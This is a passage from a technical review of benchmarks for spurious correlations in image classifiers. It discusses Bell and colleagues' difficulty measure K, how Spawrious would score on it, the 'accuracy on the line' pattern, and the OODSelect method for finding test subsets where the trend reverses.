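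The NICO++ ranking may still be very noisy. In Bell and colleagues' own training runs, three methods had worst-group accuracies of 37.78%, 35.56% and 33.33% on NICO++, which correspond to 17, 16 and 15 correct out of 45. Three runs on a worst group of 15 images would produce such numbers, and they did train each method three times. If the group is that small, chance alone can move a score by about seven points, more than the standard deviation across methods. Noise would explain why the NICO++ ranking does not agree with the Waterbirds ranking, but it would not by itself reverse the order.

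The best method on Waterbirds also changed in the new runs, to LISA, which trains on blends of two images and scored 86.98%. The evidence that method rankings differ between datasets is therefore stronger than the evidence for any one method's rank.

### The three requirements

Bell and colleagues proposed three requirements for a valid benchmark:

1. Ordinary training must fail on it, in the sense that an ERM network does much worse on some groups than on others. They measured this by the standard deviation of the network's accuracy across groups.
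2. The benchmark must tell methods apart. They measured this by the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods.
3. The benchmark must agree with similar benchmarks and disagree with dissimilar ones.

The third requirement needs a measure of similarity, because the harm depends on how easily the network can learn the context and the class, as well as on correlation strength.

Bell and colleagues therefore defined a quantity K, the difficulty of the task that is due to the spurious correlation. It compares two networks on the test group with the lowest accuracy:

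$$K = \log \frac{P(Y^{\text{WG}}_{\text{test}} \mid X^{\text{WG}}_{\text{test}}, M_{\text{RW}})}{P(Y^{\text{WG}}_{\text{test}} \mid X^{\text{WG}}_{\text{test}}, M_{\text{ERM}})}$$

X and Y are the images and correct labels of that group. M_ERM is a network trained with ERM, and M_RW is the same kind of network trained with a reweighted loss. The weight of image i is

$$w_i = \frac{N}{N_{a_i, y_i}}$$

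where N is the number of training images and the denominator is the number of training images with the same context and class. A Waterbirds picture of a waterbird on land gets a weight of 4,795/56, or about 86, and one of a landbird on land gets 1.4. Reweighting thus makes it costly to ignore the minority groups. K is large if the reweighted network gives much higher probabilities to the correct labels than the ERM network does, and about zero if the two do equally well.

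The published values run from −0.47 to 2.39. A sum over hundreds of images would be much larger, so K is probably an average per image. If so, and if the logarithms are natural, the value of 1.32 for Waterbirds means that the reweighted network gave the correct label about 3.7 times as much probability as the ERM network did, for example 75% instead of 20%.

### Checking K on altered datasets

Bell and colleagues changed Waterbirds and CelebA in ways that should raise or lower K. K rose with correlation strength on both datasets. Adding noise to the birds also raised K, because the background then became the easier cue. Adding noise to the backgrounds or replacing them with plain grey lowered K, except in a version with no correlation between bird and background, where there was nothing to lower.

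They also created Citybirds by replacing the Waterbirds backgrounds with streets and farmland, keeping the same group sizes. Its K was 1.32, the same as for Waterbirds. K hardly changed when GroupDRO replaced reweighting in the formula (r = 0.97 between the two versions), and it was similar across different learning rates and batch sizes.

K became less reliable when they assigned wrong context labels to some images. Generated images get their context labels from the prompt, so on a set like Spawrious, K would be accurate only if the generator had drawn the location named in the prompt.

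### Which benchmarks passed

For the third requirement, Bell and colleagues plotted how well each benchmark agreed with the others against the difference in K, then fitted a straight line. They expected a valid benchmark to show a steep fall, meaning that agreement disappears as benchmarks become less alike. The table gives the fall per unit of K, along with the other two measures.

| Benchmark | K | Spread across groups, ERM (points) | Spread across methods (points) | Fall in r per unit of K |
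|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.57 | 11.01 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 1.35 | 31.52 | 22.94 | 0.33 |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 1.00 | 19.40 | 8.06 | 0.30 |
| Colored MNIST (colored digits) | 0.80 | 35.68 | 22.45 | 0.24 |
| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.84 | 2.95 | 0.15 |
| ImageNetBG (nine broad ImageNet classes) | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |
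| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.47 | 2.96 | −0.01 |
| MultiNLI (pairs of sentences) | −0.15 | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 |

They concluded that ImageNetBG meets none of the requirements and that MultiNLI and Animals vs. Plants fail the third. MultiNLI was never meant to test for spurious correlations, so its failure is not a criticism of the dataset.

Animals vs. Plants, the most informative row, is a control that Bell and colleagues built from photographs from Asia and Europe, with the same group sizes as Waterbirds. Continent is correlated with class, but a classifier using a pretrained network's features could not identify the continent better than chance. ERM accuracy still varied by 6.47 points across groups, so unequal accuracy across groups is not enough to show that a network relies on context.

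Some of the verdicts are weakly supported. Bell and colleagues give no cutoffs, and ImageNetBG fails with a spread across methods of 2.16 points, while MetaShift passes with 2.95. Their setup also has no background labels for ImageNetBG, so they could not compare images of the same class on different backgrounds. The missing labels may partly explain ImageNetBG's small spread.

The slopes have problems too. Waterbirds and Citybirds show the same birds, so their results would probably agree whatever their K, which helps give them the two steepest slopes. MultiNLI's slope depends on comparing a text network with image networks, because the audit had only one other text benchmark. Bell and colleagues themselves note that K values from different kinds of network are not comparable.

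### Choosing a method by the closest benchmark

Bell and colleagues also recommended using K to choose a method for a new dataset, by finding the valid benchmark with the closest K and using the method that performed best on it. They tested this by treating each of eight datasets in turn as the new one. On five of the eight, the chosen method matched or beat both GroupDRO, which had the best average over all benchmarks, and ReSample, which draws equal numbers of images from each group and had the best average over the valid benchmarks.

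Averaged over the eight datasets, the method that won on the closest benchmark beat GroupDRO by only about a third of a point and trailed ReSample by half a point. Most of the deficit came from MetaShift, where that method was LISA, with a worst-group accuracy of 72.31% compared with 80.00% for ReSample. K seems more useful for describing benchmarks than for selecting methods.

### What K would be on Spawrious

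Bell and colleagues cite Spawrious but did not test it. For its many-to-many versions, K is easy to predict from the formula and the benchmark's design. In these versions, two breeds share two backgrounds in training and swap backgrounds with the other pair of breeds at test.

Lynch and colleagues made the eight training groups of these versions equal in size. Each contains 3,168 of the 25,344 images, so every image gets the weight 25,344/3,168 = 8. Multiplying the whole loss by eight does not change which network minimizes it. It also doesn't change the path of training much, because Bell and colleagues used Adam, which rescales its steps to the size of the gradients. M_RW and M_ERM therefore differ only in their random seed, and K is about 0.

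But the 2023 experiments showed that ERM does fail on these versions. Bell and colleagues interpret a K near zero to mean that the spurious correlation is not a dominant factor, which would be wrong here. The formula relies on reweighting to discourage the network from using the context, which is possible only if the training set contains images that break the correlation.

The one-to-one versions do contain such images, because all four breeds share one background. Across both training environments, each breed has 5,828 images on its own background and 508 on the shared one. Reweighting raises the shared background's share of the total weight from 8% to half. K should be positive on these versions, but it would probably understate the difficulty because every jungle image in the reweighted data still shows a bulldog.

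Spawrious has images of every breed in every location, so someone could replace M_RW with a better reference network, trained on a set in which all combinations are equally common. K would then compare the ERM network with one whose training data had no correlation between background and breed.

### The other two requirements on Spawrious

The first test would also need to change. Bell and colleagues compare an ERM network's accuracy across test groups, but every test group in Spawrious has an unfamiliar pairing of class and background. A classifier that used only the background would score 0% on all of them, so the test would show no gap between groups and no failing group, even though ordinary training had failed completely.

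Adding familiar pairings to the test set would fix this. In the 2026 retest of the version that loads as m2m_hard, an ERM network averaged 74.9% on the eight new groups. If it scored 98% on eight familiar groups, the standard deviation across all 16 would be at least 11.5 points, close to the 12.65 for Waterbirds.

How well Spawrious separates methods depends on the version. Across the six methods with retest results on every version, the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy was about ten points on m2m_hard but less than two on O2O-Easy, lower than on ImageNetBG. The sample is only six methods, not 22, but O2O-Easy is evidently of little use for ranking them.

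The retest also allows a rough check of whether the benchmarks agree. Across the same six methods, the correlation between worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and the average over the three many-to-many versions is r = 0.39. It rises to 0.97 when the Waterbirds scores are those obtained after Roder and Schweighofer removed the minority images. Much of this rise comes from the two methods that separate the object from its background, which lead on both benchmarks. Still, it suggests that the presence of minority images in training matters more for agreement than whether a benchmark uses pasted birds or generated dogs. K cannot capture this, because reweighting also fails on Waterbirds without minority images, where only one group per class remains and the weights merely balance the classes.

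### Accuracy on the line

The second audit concerns benchmarks for domain generalization, the ability of a network to work on data from a setting it has not seen. Researchers have trained many networks on the same data and plotted their accuracy on shifted images against their accuracy on familiar ones. On most benchmarks the points fall close to a rising straight line, so networks that do better on familiar images also do better on shifted ones, a pattern called accuracy on the line.

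A follow-up paper, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, gives the definition formally. The pattern holds if, for some slope a and a small tolerance ε, every network f satisfies

$$\left|\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{familiar}}(f)) - a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f))\right| \le \epsilon$$

The probit function, Φ⁻¹, turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 97.7% into about 2. This stretches the scale near 100%, where one-point gains are harder. If a is positive, the line rises. Researchers summarize the pattern by the correlation r between the two transformed accuracies.

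Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues argue that many popular benchmarks are misspecified, meaning that the shift does not change the spurious correlations enough to hurt a network that uses them. On such benchmarks, a method that removes the spurious cue gains nothing. This would explain why ERM often has the best accuracy on shifted data, even though theory suggests that networks relying on unstable correlations should fail there. Many had instead taken rising lines as a sign that spurious correlations rarely do harm outside the laboratory and that improving ordinary accuracy is enough.

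This offers a new explanation for why Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found in 2020 that carefully tuned ERM matched the best methods on the DomainBed datasets. According to Lynch and colleagues, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had wondered whether some of those tasks were impossible, such as classifying cartoons after training on photographs. Lynch and colleagues made a complaint similar to the audit's in 2023, writing that several existing datasets have multiple environments but never reverse a correlation at test time.

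Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article about the audit, gives a medical example. Researchers trained a network to recognize a collapsed lung in X-rays, but many of the positive images showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A network that relies on the tube will miss untreated patients. If every test hospital also X-rays its patients after treatment, relying on the tube raises accuracy at all of them, so the test cannot reveal the problem.

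### When a shift tests reliance on context

An earlier workshop paper by three of the same researchers, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, gives one sufficient condition, which is that in the shifted data the link between the non-causal feature and the label is reversed, or the feature predicts the label much less reliably. They also show that in benchmarks with such a reversal, accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data do not have a strong positive correlation.

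A small calculation, simpler than their theory, illustrates why. Suppose a classifier decides a share u of images from the context and the rest from the object. It is right with probability q when it uses the object. When it uses the context, it is right with probability ρ on familiar data and ρ′ on shifted data. Its accuracies are

$$\text{familiar} = u\rho + (1-u)q, \qquad \text{shifted} = u\rho' + (1-u)q$$

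The table shows three classifiers that differ only in u, with q = 90% and ρ = 95%.

| Share of images decided from context | Familiar accuracy | Shifted accuracy, ρ′ = 92% | Shifted accuracy, ρ′ = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 50% | 92.5% | 91% | 47.5% |
| 100% | 95% | 92% | 5% |

When the link between class and context weakens only from 95% to 92%, classifiers that use the context more are more accurate on both tests, so the line rises. A researcher choosing by shifted accuracy would then pick the background-only classifier. When the pairing reverses, the line falls. The line switches from rising to falling at ρ′ = q, where the context becomes a worse guide than the object. It can fall without a full reversal, and already does at ρ′ = 50%, where the context carries no information in a two-class task.

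The audit reports that most current benchmarks show a rising line. Stanford HAI lists its recommendations to researchers:

- prefer benchmarks that do not show the pattern
- avoid averaging results over datasets, because an average can hide large differences
- be careful about the data used to choose between models

The last of these applies to Spawrious. The 2023 experiments chose settings by accuracy on familiar images, which is safe only if accuracy on the new pairings rises with it. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* instead sets aside 10% of the images in each Spawrious test group for validation. This is a better guide to performance on the new pairings, but it also gives the method images of groups that the training set lacks, so scores from the two approaches are not directly comparable.

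### Why a rising line can also appear on a reversed test

Reversing the pairing doesn't guarantee a falling line. The calculation above varied only how much networks rely on context. Networks also differ in how well they recognize the object, and this pushes the line toward a rising slope.

Suppose now that every network decides 30% of images from the context and the rest from the object, and that the pairing reverses from ρ = 95% to ρ′ = 5%. A network that recognizes the object 70% of the time scores 77.5% on familiar images and 50.5% on shifted ones. One that recognizes it 95% of the time scores 95% and 68%. Accuracy on shifted images rises with accuracy on familiar ones, yet each network loses 27 points because it relies on the context.

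A rising line therefore has two possible explanations. The shift may be too mild to penalize networks that use the context, as the audit argues, or it may penalize all of them, while the networks in the comparison differ mainly in how well they recognize the classes. The size of the drop in accuracy helps to distinguish these explanations, since a mild shift in the context would only slightly reduce the accuracy of networks that use it. It does not settle the question alone, because shifted images can be harder for other reasons.

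Spawrious meets the reversal condition by design, so the audit's argument implies that networks that differ mainly in how much they rely on the background should not form a rising line.

Fitting any line to the published scores would be difficult, though, because scores on familiar images vary so little. Lynch and colleagues report that all methods reached 98–99% on those images, a range of about 0.3 on the probit scale, while their ResNets scored from 42% to 90% on the new pairings, a range of about 1.5. The many-to-many design helps explain this pattern, because even a network that uses the background must learn to tell two breeds apart to do well in training.

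Widening the range of familiar accuracy would mean including poor networks, such as small ones trained without pretraining. These would probably do badly on both tests because they cannot tell the breeds apart, and they would tilt the line upward. For Spawrious, r would therefore depend heavily on which networks a researcher included. Each network's drop from familiar to reversed pairings is a more direct measure, and it does not depend on the other networks.

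### Wrong labels can reverse the line too

A falling line is not clear evidence of a well-designed shift either. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when some training labels are wrong, using Colored MNIST, in which a digit's color matches its label with a set probability. They trained small networks to fit every training label, then tested them on correctly labeled images with a weaker link between color and label.

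Accuracy on the training mixture and accuracy on the shifted test rose together when few labels were wrong, but the relationship became negative when many were. The same happened with FMoW, a collection of satellite images, where the relationship was positive with clean labels and negative with noisy ones. It was also positive with noisy labels when training stopped before the network had fitted all the errors.

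So the direction of the line can change with label quality and training length, even if the pairing of class and context stays the same. Generated benchmarks take their labels from prompts, so some labels are wrong, although Spawrious seems to have few such errors.

### Finding the images where the line reverses

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) asked whether a rising line, on which networks with higher accuracy on familiar images also do better on shifted ones, could hide a subset of images where they do worse. In a made-up example, network A scores 80% on familiar images and network B 90%. On 60% of the shifted images, A scores 60% and B 90%. On the other 40%, A scores 50% and B 40%. B scores higher on the shifted images overall, 70% to 56%, but lower on the second group.

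Their method, OODSelect, searches for such images. For each dataset, they trained between about 700 and 4,200 networks of many kinds, from AlexNet, a design from 2012, to vision transformers. They recorded which shifted images each network classified correctly. The method then chooses a set of S images on which the relationship between familiar and shifted accuracy is as negative as possible:

$$\min_{\mathbf{s}}\; \text{corr}\big(\text{acc}_{\text{familiar}}, \text{acc}^{\mathbf{s}}_{\text{shifted}}\big) + \lambda\,\big(S - \lVert \mathbf{s} \rVert_1\big)^2$$

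The vector s has one entry per shifted image, between 0 (leave it out) and 1 (include it). The first term is r across the networks, counting only the selected images. The second is a penalty that keeps the number of selected images close to S. The familiar accuracies and the list of networks stay fixed.

A search over thousands of images can easily find an accidental pattern. To guard against this, they chose the images using 60% of the networks, tuned the procedure on another 20%, and measured r on the remaining 20%. The table gives the largest subset on which r was −0.3 or lower. They treat values between −0.3 and 0.3 as weak.

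| Shifted test set | Examples | r on all of them | Largest subset with a falling line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a hospital not used in training | 71,433 | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) |
| Camelyon tissue slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) |
| Camelyon tissue slides, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) |
| Terra Incognita wildlife cameras | 6,122 | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) |
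| PACS, sketches of objects | 3,929 | 0.81 | 250 (6%) |

On a seventh set, VLCS, which tests object recognition on photographs from a different collection, the share was 30%. PACS showed almost no falling line, which fits its design, because the shift from photographs, paintings and cartoons to sketches changes image style without deliberately reversing a link between class and context.

The selected images sometimes have something in common. In Terra Incognita, they include partly hidden animals and infrared pictures, while the images left out resemble the training photographs, such as a bobcat in the center of the frame in daylight. In the X-rays, certain lung-lining conditions are more common among the selected patients. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues tried to describe the subsets automatically with language and vision models, but the descriptions were inconsistent.

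### How far OODSelect supports the audit

The follow-up strengthens the audit's claim that a rising line does not rule out harmful correlations. Random subsets of the same size kept a strongly positive r, so using fewer images does not by itself explain the reversal. The reversal also held, though more weakly, when the researchers chose the images using some families of networks and tested other families on them.

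It is less certain that spurious correlations cause the reversal, because wrong labels in the test set would also produce it. On a two-class task, a network that is right 95% of the time will match the wrong label on only 5% of the mislabeled images, while one that is right 70% of the time will match it on 30%. The better network therefore scores lower on those images, even if context has no effect.

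Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues address this by selecting the most often misclassified images instead. They report that r is then close to zero, and conclude that OODSelect does not confuse spurious correlations with general difficulty. But if nearly every network gets an image wrong, their scores on it hardly differ, and r will be close to zero whatever the reason for the errors. Images that weak networks often get "right" and strong ones rarely do would make r negative, and this control leaves most of them out. Nor was r always near zero in the control. On the X-rays, it was between −0.30 and −0.44 for subsets of 2,500 to 10,000 of the most misclassified images. Wrong labels can hardly account for three quarters of the X-rays, but they could account for part of the smaller subsets.

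Another objection is that a correlation that helps on average should not count as spurious. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues reply that real-world test data often contain the same biases as the training data, so average accuracy can be high even when particular patients or groups of people get worse results. The same argument is made for measuring worst-group accuracy, but here the data have no group labels.

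They also tested vision-language models that had not been trained specifically on these datasets. On the selected images, r for these models was strongly positive, from 0.62 on VLCS to 1.00 on Camelyon. They warn against taking this as evidence of robustness, since the "familiar" and shifted images may both be new to such a model, or it may have seen both during its own training.

Spawrious and Waterbirds are not among the OODSelect datasets, but either would be a useful test of the method. Their designers know the class and context of every image, so a researcher could mix images with familiar and reversed pairings in one test set, hide the group labels and run OODSelect. If it detects reliance on context, most of the images it selects should come from the reversed groups. Mislabeling a known number of the test images would show whether it selects those too.
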